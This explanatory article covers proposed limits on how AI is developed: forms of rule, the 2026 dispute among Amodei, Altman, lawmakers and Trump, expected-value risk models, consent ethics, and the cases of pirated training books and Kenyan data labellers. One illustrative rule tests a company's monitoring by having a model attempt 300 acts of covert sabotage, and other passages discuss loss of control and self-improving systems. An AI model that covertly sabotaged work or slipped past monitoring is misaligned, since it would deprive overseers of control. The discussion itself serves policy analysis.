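# Limits on the Methods and Costs of AI Development

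## What does it mean to say that AI may not be developed by any means or at any cost?

Limits on the methods and costs of AI development are rules that stop companies from building or testing artificial intelligence in certain ways, or from imposing more than a set amount of risk or burden on other people in the process. These rules can be part of a company's policy, an agreement between companies, or a law. Medicine has long had both kinds of limit. Researchers may not enrol patients without their consent, however promising the drug, and a regulator can halt a properly run trial if too many patients fall ill.

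Most of the debate about AI concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude) that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A frontier developer usually sets out its own limits in a safety framework, a published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and when the company will hold back. In the autumn of 2026, the question became openly political. The heads of both companies argued for limits on the whole industry, two members of the US Congress proposed a ban, and President Donald Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage the technology.

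### Means and costs

The principle that AI may not be developed by any means or at any cost holds that some methods are unacceptable whatever they achieve, and that some costs are too high whatever method produces them.

Suppose a developer wants to learn whether its new model can break into hospital computers, so it has the model attack the live network of a hospital that never agreed to take part. The model fails, no patient is harmed, and the test costs a few hundred dollars. A limit on cost would not prohibit this test, but any rule against attacking people who have not consented would, even if the test led to a useful security fix.

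Suppose a developer licenses all its data, tests only on isolated machines and gets consent from everyone involved, but its data centre draws so much electricity that nearby towns lose power on winter evenings. Even if no step in the project were objectionable, the burden on the neighbours would still be too high.

Some proposals restrict a method because of its possible costs. The main example is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar target it in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill they unveiled in September 2026, as Common Dreams reported. Their reason is the danger that people lose control of the resulting systems. Safety research could one day remove most of the case for the ban by showing that this danger is negligible, but it could never remove the case against attacking the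 hospital, which rests on consent.

The methods developers use also affect how much risk they impose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the odds of disaster from AI aren't fixed. He says they depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and that the right choices can make the risk very small. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts the larger claim without arguing for it. Limits on methods could be most of what is needed if careful work does make the risk very small, but otherwise a developer could follow every approved method and still impose a risk that only a ceiling on risk would stop.

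### Four forms of rule

A limit on methods rules out a way of building or testing AI regardless of the benefit it would bring. The hospital rule is such a limit, and a ban on recursive self-improvement has the same form.

A cost ceiling limits the risk that development may create, the resources it may use or the burden it may place on others. A simple example is a cap on the computing power used in a single training run. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to such caps.

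A condition allows a developer to take a step only after showing something, such as that its safeguards are adequate. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a strict condition to the UN Security Council, that no one should train an AI system without a strong case that it will remain under human control (ANI, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*).

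A rate limit restricts how fast development may move from one step to the next. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait.

Each form of limit can fail in a different way. A condition that nobody can meet is effectively a ban, and one that developers assess for themselves may not limit them at all. A rate limit provides time but doesn't determine how anyone uses it, so a careless company can wait out its 60 days and carry on as before. A cost ceiling needs a number, which is hard to estimate for disasters that have never happened. A limit on methods needs only a clear description, so it is comparatively easy to check, but it is also easy to evade by doing nearly the same thing under another name.

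### Turning "do not train recklessly" into a rule

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, Amodei (2026) called building AI too fast "reckless". A developer can sign a rule against recklessness without changing anything, since no developer thinks its own training is reckless. For a limit to be checkable, two inspectors with the same facts should reach the same verdict, and this requires the limit to have eight parts. The table fills them in for one possible rule, using illustrative numbers. FLOP are single arithmetic operations on a computer, and their total measures the computing power used on a model.

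| Part | One way to fill it in |
|---|---|
| What the rule limits | Starting any training run that will use more than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| How to measure compliance | An outside team has the developer's best existing model attempt 300 acts of covert sabotage in a sealed copy of the company's systems, and counts how many the company's monitoring catches |
| The threshold | The monitoring catches all 300 |
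| The action the rule requires | After any miss, the run does not start; the developer repairs its monitoring and faces 300 new attempts |
| Who decides | A tester with a government licence rules on pass or fail |
| The exceptions | Runs that serve only to improve monitoring, with the tester's approval beforehand |
| Who checks | An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access, reads the computing logs for runs that started without a pass |
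| The penalty | A fine of three times what the developer gained by starting early |

The rule counts FLOP because a developer can estimate them before a training run begins, whereas nobody can count danger. This makes the trigger crude, since a smaller run may also produce a dangerous model.

The rule requires 300 attempts because a perfect score on 30 would show very little. If the monitoring misses one act in a hundred, its chance of catching 30 in a row is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. Its chance of catching 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a perfect score on 300 is decent evidence that the true miss rate is below 1%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that they resemble what the next model would try. The second assumption is the weakest part of the rule, because the next model will be more capable than the one tested.

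Deciding whether a company may start a run is a separate job from checking that it has waited for permission. The tester could carry out the 300 attempts carefully while the company secretly started its run in another building, and only someone with access to the logs would notice. The exception needs checking too, because work on monitoring and work on capability can look much alike from outside. A fine makes starting early unprofitable on average only if it exceeds G/p, where G is the developer's gain from starting early and p is its own estimate of the chance of being caught. A fine of three times the gain therefore deters only a company that puts that chance above one in three.

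A rule that allows training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP only after a test is a condition. It would be a cost ceiling on computing power if it banned those runs outright, and a rate limit if it replaced the test with a fixed wait.

Amodei's proposed law, as Diario TI describes it, specifies many of the eight parts. It would cover frontier companies but not smaller ones. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block a training run, an internal use or a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators would be embedded in the companies, roughly as bank supervisors are in banks, and the waiting period would not apply to safety work. Compliance would be compulsory, as in aviation and medicines, and companies could still face civil suits. However, Amodei suggests no values for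 the thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency. There is a case for this, since a number in a statute can become outdated within months in this field, but until the agency sets the thresholds, no one can tell which training runs would pass.

### Where in development a limit can apply

A rule also has to specify when it takes effect. Developers take a model through roughly six stages, which overlap in practice.

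The developer first collects the text, code, images and human-written answers that the model will learn from. Limits at this stage concern consent, copyright and privacy, and the removal of hazardous material such as instructions for growing dangerous pathogens.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across that collection and acquires most of its general knowledge. The run takes a great many chips and advance planning, so an outsider with access can learn of it before it starts. Caps on computing power and the rule in the table both suit this stage well.

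The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Limits can govern which tasks the model practises and what it can access while practising, because a model connected to live systems can do damage long before it is finished.

Testing is the attempt to find out what the model can do, including the worst it can do. The hospital example is a case of testing. A test of a dangerous ability has to get the model to use that ability, so the limits at this stage cover isolation, consent and the removal of safeguards for the test.

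Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Staff may have the model write software or help train its successor, so recursive self-improvement would happen during internal deployment, out of public sight. Rules that apply only once a model is released don't cover this use. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks before they train or internally deploy an advanced model, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

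Public release gives customers and strangers access to a model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can still restrict or withdraw it, but a developer that publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model) cannot recall them.

### The dispute in 2026

*Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the post "People must remain in control of the future" on 30 November 2026. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. They want every frontier developer to make the same commitment. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so they are not arguing for stopping now.

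Altman and Brockman propose a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Their reason for the limit is that even a perfectly aligned system, one whose aims match what its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. But the proposal leaves most of the rule unspecified. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity (how well a model predicts text), but they don't say how to measure the surrender of control or who would declare that it was about to happen. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot".

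Amodei published his second essay the same day. He holds that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This sets a kind of limit on the costs Anthropic would accept, but the company's own belief determines when that limit is reached. Outsiders cannot tell what evidence would change that belief, or whether it has already changed. Diario TI reports that Amodei concedes that self-regulation is insufficient, because a single noncompliant company could endanger the public.

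Karpf (2026) had made this point against Amodei's first essay in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should police itself when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection counts against letting companies set their own limits, but it doesn't weaken the case for having limits. Casar drew a stronger conclusion from Amodei's second essay and again called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams reports that his bill with Sanders defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The ban could therefore cover a system for its general ability alone, whatever its safeguards.

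At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing of AI". Less than an hour later, Trump rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control it (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said (Mint, *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*). More than 20 countries had recently called for stronger safeguards, but neither the United States nor China had signed the call.

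Trump had just announced that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so he was promising to encourage AI in general, while Altman and Brockman use the term only for systems far more capable than people. He also hedged his promise. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, quotes him as saying that "we have to be careful", and RedState's *Trump* (2026) reports that he added that law enforcement bodies will "rein things in if we have to". Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, found no official transcript on the day, and outlets differ on some of the wording. Taken together, the remarks leave room for prosecutors to act after something has gone wrong, but reject international limits set in advance.

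His reasons were that whoever wins the AI race wins outright, that the technology will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and that the people who now predict disaster are the same ones who were wrong about global warming. The third reason depends on his false claim that climate change is a hoax, which Kovac corrects. The first two are serious objections to cost ceilings and rate limits, because those can slow a leading country down. They are much weaker objections to a rule such as the one about the hospital network, which a leading country could follow while keeping almost all of its lead.

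## Could the benefits of AI justify any method or any risk?

Keeping the rule about the hospital network means giving up little, so it doesn't show whether a limit should hold when keeping it means giving up a lot. Suppose the attack would teach the developer how to build a defence that later saved a thousand patients. Or suppose a new system had a 5% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise cure every known disease. According to an old tradition in philosophy, medicine and religion, gains of this size don't settle the question. More recently, economists and philosophers have calculated how much risk such gains would justify, and some of their answers are startlingly high.

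### Limits that benefits cannot buy off

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea its best-known modern form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint restricts what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, however good. Nozick imagines a mob killing and burning its way through a town, and someone who could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If his goal is to minimize rights violations, he should punish the man, since one violation is fewer than many, but if rights are side constraints, he may not. The same reasoning applies to the hospital attack. A developer can't justify it by counting the patients it would later save, because the developer needs the hospital's consent however many patients that is.

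Nozick based this on Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that people must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" leaves room for a patient to use her doctor as a means of getting well, because the doctor has agreed to it. On Onora O'Neill's reading, I use you merely as a means when I involve you in a plan you could not in principle agree to, such as any plan that depends on deceiving or forcing you. A developer that secretly tests its model on a live hospital network does this to the staff and patients.

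Kant's rule fits the risk of extinction less well. A company that risks the lives of farmers in Chad isn't using them, since its plan would work just as well if they didn't exist. Their complaint is that the company exposed them to grave danger without asking. Similarly, a man who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger at a sleeping stranger's head wrongs the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire, and even if a friend had promised a million pounds to charity in return.

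Medicine has the most explicit rules on this question. American judges set out the Nuremberg Code in 1947, at the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. The Code requires each subject's voluntary consent. It also requires that the risk never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem the experiment would solve, so it permits more risk when the problem is more important. Ending all disease may be the most important humanitarian problem, and a researcher who followed only the limit on risk could use it to defend an enormous one.

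Other parts of the Nuremberg Code also weigh against using AI's benefits to justify a catastrophic risk. The results must be ones that no other method could produce, and subjects must be free to leave, which nobody could do if the experiment were on the whole planet. Researchers also may not begin if they have reason to expect death or disabling injury. The judges allowed that this last rule might "perhaps" give way where the doctors serve as subjects themselves. AI developers could claim this exception, since they would die along with everyone else in a catastrophe. But the exception doesn't remove the requirement of consent, so accepting a risk for themselves wouldn't entitle developers to impose it on people who haven't agreed to it.

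The stated theme of the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. The pope signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the letter in which the Catholic Church took up the treatment of industrial workers. Leo XIII called it shameful to use people as things for gain, a view close to Kant's, and argued that a wage too low to live on is unjust even if the worker has agreed to it. Applied to AI, this would make consent necessary but not sufficient, so a developer couldn't justify paying the people who label its training data too little to live on, on the grounds that they had agreed to it.

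William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before he resigned, reached a related position. In 2024 he drew up principles for people building a technology this dangerous, using the Manhattan Project as his model case. The physicists who joined it and the officials who used the bomb on Japan could both plausibly argue that the consequences justified what they did. Saunders takes this as a reason to distrust such arguments when the people making them may be misinformed or biased. He thinks people should impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit, and under the broadest legitimate authority they can get. He also thinks that before they race to build something dangerous first, they should seriously try the alternatives and ask how bad it would be if the rival won. During the race, they should keep checking how close the rival is and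 know how they would stop. Joseph Rotblat stopped working on the Manhattan Project once it became clear that Germany would not get the bomb.

These principles are weaker than side constraints, because enough evidence would satisfy them. Saunders at first suggested that the benefits might have to be ten times the costs. A critic replied that this margin would cripple most honest developers, and Saunders moved to requiring something like a 95% chance that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for one's own bias. The issue had come up in his work at OpenAI. An early draft of the company's safety framework didn't say whether it would release a model that it knew to be in its highest category of risk, and a senior executive asked, in effect, whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for ruling it out, and OpenAI then committed not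 to release such a model unless it could reduce the risk.

### The cost of waiting

The case for developing AI quickly starts from the dangers people already face. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares AI development to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The argument is more striking because it comes from Bostrom, who, as Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 445*, introduced many people to the idea that superintelligence could be dangerous.

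His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 more years. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out to about 1,400 more years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

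Bostrom means this as a break-even point for life expectancy, and doesn't claim that a 97% risk would be acceptable. The figure also depends heavily on its assumptions. A table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the break-even at 33% if success adds only 20 years to the average life. If we keep the 1,400 years but discount the future at 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, his formula gives about 44%.

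The more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before the launch and that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is over nine years. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19%. At that level, another year of work would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about two in every hundred people would the same year die who would have benefited from a successful launch. Faster progress on safety justifies waiting for a lower risk. If the risk halved every year, the best time to launch would be when it reached a little over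 3%.

The death rate in this calculation is too high. Deaths of 170,000 a day come to 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of the world's population, while Bostrom's model uses 2.5%. An average of 40 years left doesn't mean that a fortieth of people die each year, because most of the deaths come late. With the actual rate in the same formula, and safety risks still falling by a tenth each year, the launch point drops from 19% to about 6%. That is still a far larger risk than any regulator accepts elsewhere.

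In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then delay its full use for months or a few years, because he thinks researchers will learn fastest about safety once they have the finished system to study. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also says that his models don't imply any particular policy by themselves, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Work might move to less careful countries or to military programmes exempt from the pause. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A brief moratorium might also become permanent.

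Accelerationists, who want developers to build advanced AI as fast as they can, often rely on the claim that rivals will build it anyway. They have a better argument, which uses their opponents' premise about consent. An 80-year-old woman with a failing heart never consented to a moratorium. If superintelligence would have cured her, the people who delayed it left her to die for the sake of younger, healthier people. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait for better odds. Many governments give extra weight to the worst-off in their policies, and doing so here would favor an even earlier launch.

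Not everyone with fewer years left sees it this way. Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances in *full speed ahead*. Bostrom allows for this kind of disagreement, because people who expect different odds will want different dates, whatever their age.

The lives lost to delay are a weaker argument against short waits than they first appear. The longest wait in Amodei's proposed law is 90 days. Two assumptions favor the accelerationists: that each 90-day wait postpones superintelligence by the full 90 days, and that all deaths would have stopped on the day it launched. Under these assumptions, about 15 million people, or 0.2% of the world's population, would die because of the wait. The wait would still save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.2 percentage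 points. Whether it achieves that depends on what developers do with the time, but the required reduction is small.

### Jones's stopping rule

In Bostrom's model, nearly all the benefit comes from longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones begins with wealth, and asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer each year but might kill everyone. The two main quantities in his model are g, the rate at which consumption per person grows for each year of use, and d, the probability of extinction in each year. After T years, consumption per person has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−dT).

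Let u(c) be how good a year of life is for someone who consumes c, with death counted as zero, and let u′(c) be the added wellbeing per unit of extra consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), but it also has a probability d of losing everything, an expected loss of d × u(c). Dividing both by c × u′(c) turns the gain into g and the loss into d × v, where v = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Society should therefore carry on while d × v is less than g and stop when it exceeds g.

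For the United States, Jones puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000. The ratio, v, is a little over 6, which he rounds to 6. His main example has growth of 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and an extinction risk, d, of 1% a year. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". At the start, d × v is 6%, which is less than the 10% growth rate, so society should use the AI.

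As people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more to them relative to other purchases, so v rises, and they should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. In that case v is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4, which means consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10% growth a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the best policy in this case carries a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

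When γ is 2, extra consumption loses value much faster and wellbeing has a ceiling. The formula for v becomes 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, so society stops after four and a half years.

| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

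These results assume a yearly risk of 1%. If it is 2%, d × v is 12% on the first day, and society should never start, whatever the value of γ.

The figures are right given the assumptions, but the gain behind the most dramatic row is small. When γ is 1, a year of life today scores 6 on Jones's scale and a year at 55 times the consumption scores 10. Multiplying 10 by the 67% chance of surviving gives 6.7, so humanity would be accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 12% rise in expected wellbeing. A small error in the estimated risk could eliminate that gain. If the true yearly risk were 1.3%, a society that believed it was 1% and ran the AI for the full 40 years would expect about 5.9, and would have done better never to start. Nobody can estimate the risk to within 0.3 percentage points. This is a good reason for the wide margin that Saunders wanted, even if we accept Jones's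 way of adding things up.

Jones also considers a one-time gamble rather than a yearly one. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. If success immediately brought infinite consumption, the figure would rise only to 7.1%, since people near the ceiling on utility gain little from being richer. But if AI also halved the ordinary death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise to 29% with the same 10% growth. Longer lives and extinction both affect people's chances of being alive, so the benefit of longer lives doesn't shrink as people get richer.

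So wealth alone can't justify a large gamble unless people value extra wealth almost as much when they are rich as when they are poor. The case for such a gamble depends on medical advances that extend life. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would add a great many years to people's lives, or who thinks less dangerous tools could do so, has little reason to accept the high figures from either model.

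### Can a limit be absolute when every action carries some risk?

Nozick saw that side constraints are hard to apply to risk. If no one may expose another person to any chance of death without consent, nobody may drive a car or light a stove in a block of flats. He asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights has to be before imposing it stops being a violation, and found no principled answer in the tradition he worked in.

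A limit on methods mostly avoids the problem, because a developer knows whether it is attacking a hospital. The developer can also usually get most of the benefit another way, such as by testing the model on a copy of the hospital's network. The problem is much worse for a ban on imposing any risk at all, because acts that impose risk range from boiling a kettle to building a superintelligence and differ mainly in degree.

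In 1972, the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that people may impose risks on each other when the risks are of a similar kind and size. Drivers endanger one another about equally, so each gets the use of the roads in return for the danger. Someone who imposes a much greater risk than he bears from others owes compensation for the harm. A frontier developer exposes the farmer in Chad to a danger that the farmer can't impose in return, and if the danger is extinction, no one will be left to compensate. Fletcher's principle explains why ordinary driving is allowed without excusing the developer, but it doesn't set a numerical limit on risk.

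Another reply is threshold deontology, the view that side constraints hold unless obeying them would lead to disaster, in which case consequences decide. Nozick left room for this view, saying he hoped to avoid the question of whether constraints give way before a "catastrophic moral horror". Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary, since there seems to be no reason why it should be permissible to sacrifice one innocent person to save a thousand, but not to save 999. The objection isn't decisive, because the law often draws arbitrary lines, such as speed limits and the age of majority.

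If a disaster can suspend the constraint, Bostrom's 62 million deaths a year seem to suspend it permanently. A threshold deontologist has two answers. First, extinction is also a disaster, so crossing the threshold doesn't by itself favour launching superintelligence. Second, breaking the constraint has to be necessary, and it may not be, because ordinary medical research or specialised AI far short of superintelligence may be able to treat ageing and disease. Bostrom accepts that this would change the timing a great deal. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence, since fewer people would die during that wait than during ten years of waiting today. Anyone who cites these deaths to justify a launch therefore has to show that nothing less dangerous would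 reduce them, much as the Nuremberg Code requires of an experiment.

### Irreversible loss, distribution and consent

Expected-value calculations can partly account for irreversible loss. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that it may be best for a society to delay a technology with large costs and large benefits when some of the costs are irreversible. A society that waits can still launch later, but it can't recover from extinction. Bostrom uses the same point when he adds safety tests to his model. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and hold back if they don't, rather than to launch on a fixed date. He adds that the tests are worth little unless the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

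These calculations do a poor job of distinguishing extinction from a very large number of deaths. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people intuitively disagree, and that counting extinction as worse would lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom confines his analysis to people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Including them can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In Jones's model, when success brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as society gives the future more weight. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because later generations would live longer too. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier paper on the same trade-off,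 found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more. The calculation can't set a limit by itself, because defensible choices about whom to count can move the answer from near zero to above 90%.

The averages also don't show who gains and who loses. Suppose success would add 20 years to everyone's life. A person with ten years left gains life expectancy if the chance of universal death is below 67%, but a child with 70 years left gains only if it is below 22%. At 40%, a launch would raise the old person's life expectancy and lower the child's. Bostrom tries several ways of weighting the sum by age, wealth or health and finds that the most plausible ones favour speed, but somebody has to choose the weights. He also allows that the probability in his formula could stand for the expected share of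 humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance of universal death is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, provided that the survivors live for 1,400 years. Few people would think the second outcome fair to those who died.

These calculations leave out consent. They give the same result whether all eight billion people have volunteered or all have refused. The comparison with surgery fails here, because a surgeon needs the patient's agreement, while a launch would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused. The woman with the failing heart does have a complaint if others delay her cure. But most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and the delay doesn't cause her disease.

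Neither a delay nor a launch could get unanimous consent, since she could veto a delay and the child's parents could veto a launch. Societies face the same problem with dams and nuclear power stations, which endanger people who voted against them. They deal with it through laws, public hearings and regulators who answer to an elected government, which is roughly what Saunders meant by broad and legitimate authority. A company that launches based on its own estimate doesn't have that authority, even if its arithmetic is correct.

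## Which ways of building and testing AI could be ruled out?

A rule could exclude several methods that developers and researchers have already used on particular books, workers, forum users and computer networks. Some of these uses led to a lawsuit, a scandal or a break-in, so there is some evidence about what would be lost under a ban and who would notice if someone violated it.

### Pirated books

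Language models learn to write from text, and books contain a great deal of well-edited text. The best-documented case of a developer taking books unlawfully is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit that three authors brought in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded a pirated library of 196,640 books. That June, he downloaded at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company added at least two million from another pirate collection. Anthropic could have bought many of these books, but Alsup wrote that it preferred to steal them to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a "legal/practice/business slog".

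Alsup ruled separately on three kinds of copying. He found that training on the books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The models learned from the books to produce new text, and the authors didn't claim that Claude had given users copies of their work. Anthropic had also bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup found that this was fair use too, because each digital copy replaced a paper one. He ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic had kept the files even after deciding not to train on them, and Alsup rejected the idea that an "exciting end product" excuses every hidden step taken to make it.

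Alsup didn't have to decide whether a developer could lawfully pirate a book, train on it at once and then delete it, but he doubted that this could ever be lawful when the book was on sale. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court judged Meta's downloads from pirate libraries in light of the training they were for. He ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of lost sales, but added that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many cases. Alsup was more lenient than Chhabria on training but stricter on downloading, and developers can't yet be sure which approach will prevail.

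Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal on 20 July in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). It covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, four times the usual minimum award of $750, and rights holders had claimed 91.3% of them by April. Only books with a timely US copyright registration qualified, so authors received nothing for most of the seven million copies, some of which were duplicates. The authors gave up their claims over past copying for training but kept those over anything Claude produces and over Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards.

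The first payments were scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026, at about 70% of each award, according to Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the official website for claimants. Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026) reports that the novelist Courtney Milan has received her payment and that Anthropic agreed to destroy the files it downloaded. Publishers with contracts still in force usually take half of each award, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Two groups of lawyers have appealed their exclusion from the fees, and one author has appealed the size of the payments and the treatment of unregistered books.

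Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $214 for each of the seven million pirated copies, many times the price of a used book, so buying the books would have cost less. But piracy gave the company the text in 2021, and it didn't start buying books in bulk until 2024. That head start may have been worth far more than the settlement to a company whose share sale, according to Infobae, raised about $93.5 billion.

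Anthropic lawfully bought millions of books without negotiating with a single author, so a ban on using pirated books would cost developers some money and cause some delay, but it wouldn't stop them from training on books. The usual defence of taking text without permission is that no developer could negotiate with millions of authors. Anthropic made that argument about licences, but its purchases weaken the argument as a defence of piracy.

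A breach is hard to detect from outside, because a model trained on stolen books looks much like one trained on bought ones. Anthropic's internal messages came out only because the authors sued, and Alsup noted that even then the company resisted disclosing which copies it had used. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary wouldn't show whether they paid for that content. An inspector would need the purchase or licence record for each source.

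Other lawsuits may decide what Alsup left open. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* lists claims against Anthropic by authors who left the settlement, music publishers and Canadian news publishers. Anthropic disputes the claims, some of which allege unauthorised downloading.

### The people who label the data

Developers also need people to write, sort and grade examples. In 2021, OpenAI needed labelled examples of abusive text to train a filter that would keep such text out of its products. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that workers in Kenya at the outsourcing firm Sama had read passages describing child sexual abuse, torture and suicide for this purpose, and had taken home $1.32 to $2 an hour. Workers told him that the material had scarred them mentally. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said that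 workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour, and that the $12.50 also covered buildings, managers and benefits.

This labelling made the product safer, and banning paid work of this kind would expose users to more disturbing material. It would be better to regulate the terms of the work by setting a minimum wage, limiting the hours spent on disturbing material, and guaranteeing proper counselling and the right to refuse a task without losing the job. Workers' agreement to the terms doesn't by itself make them fair, as Leo XIII argued about wages.

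Better terms would have cost OpenAI very little. Its contracts with Sama came to about $200,000, or 16,000 hours at the billed rate. Paying every worker another $5 an hour would have added $80,000.

Each country's wage and safety laws apply to this work, but they bind the local employer, who may be several contracts away from the company that trains the model. The industry body Partnership on AI has published voluntary guidelines on pay and conditions. If the developer had to obtain payslips and shift records from every subcontractor, a breach would show up quickly. Conditions in the Kenyan case came to light only because a journalist had internal documents and workers were willing to talk.

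### Experiments on people who have not agreed

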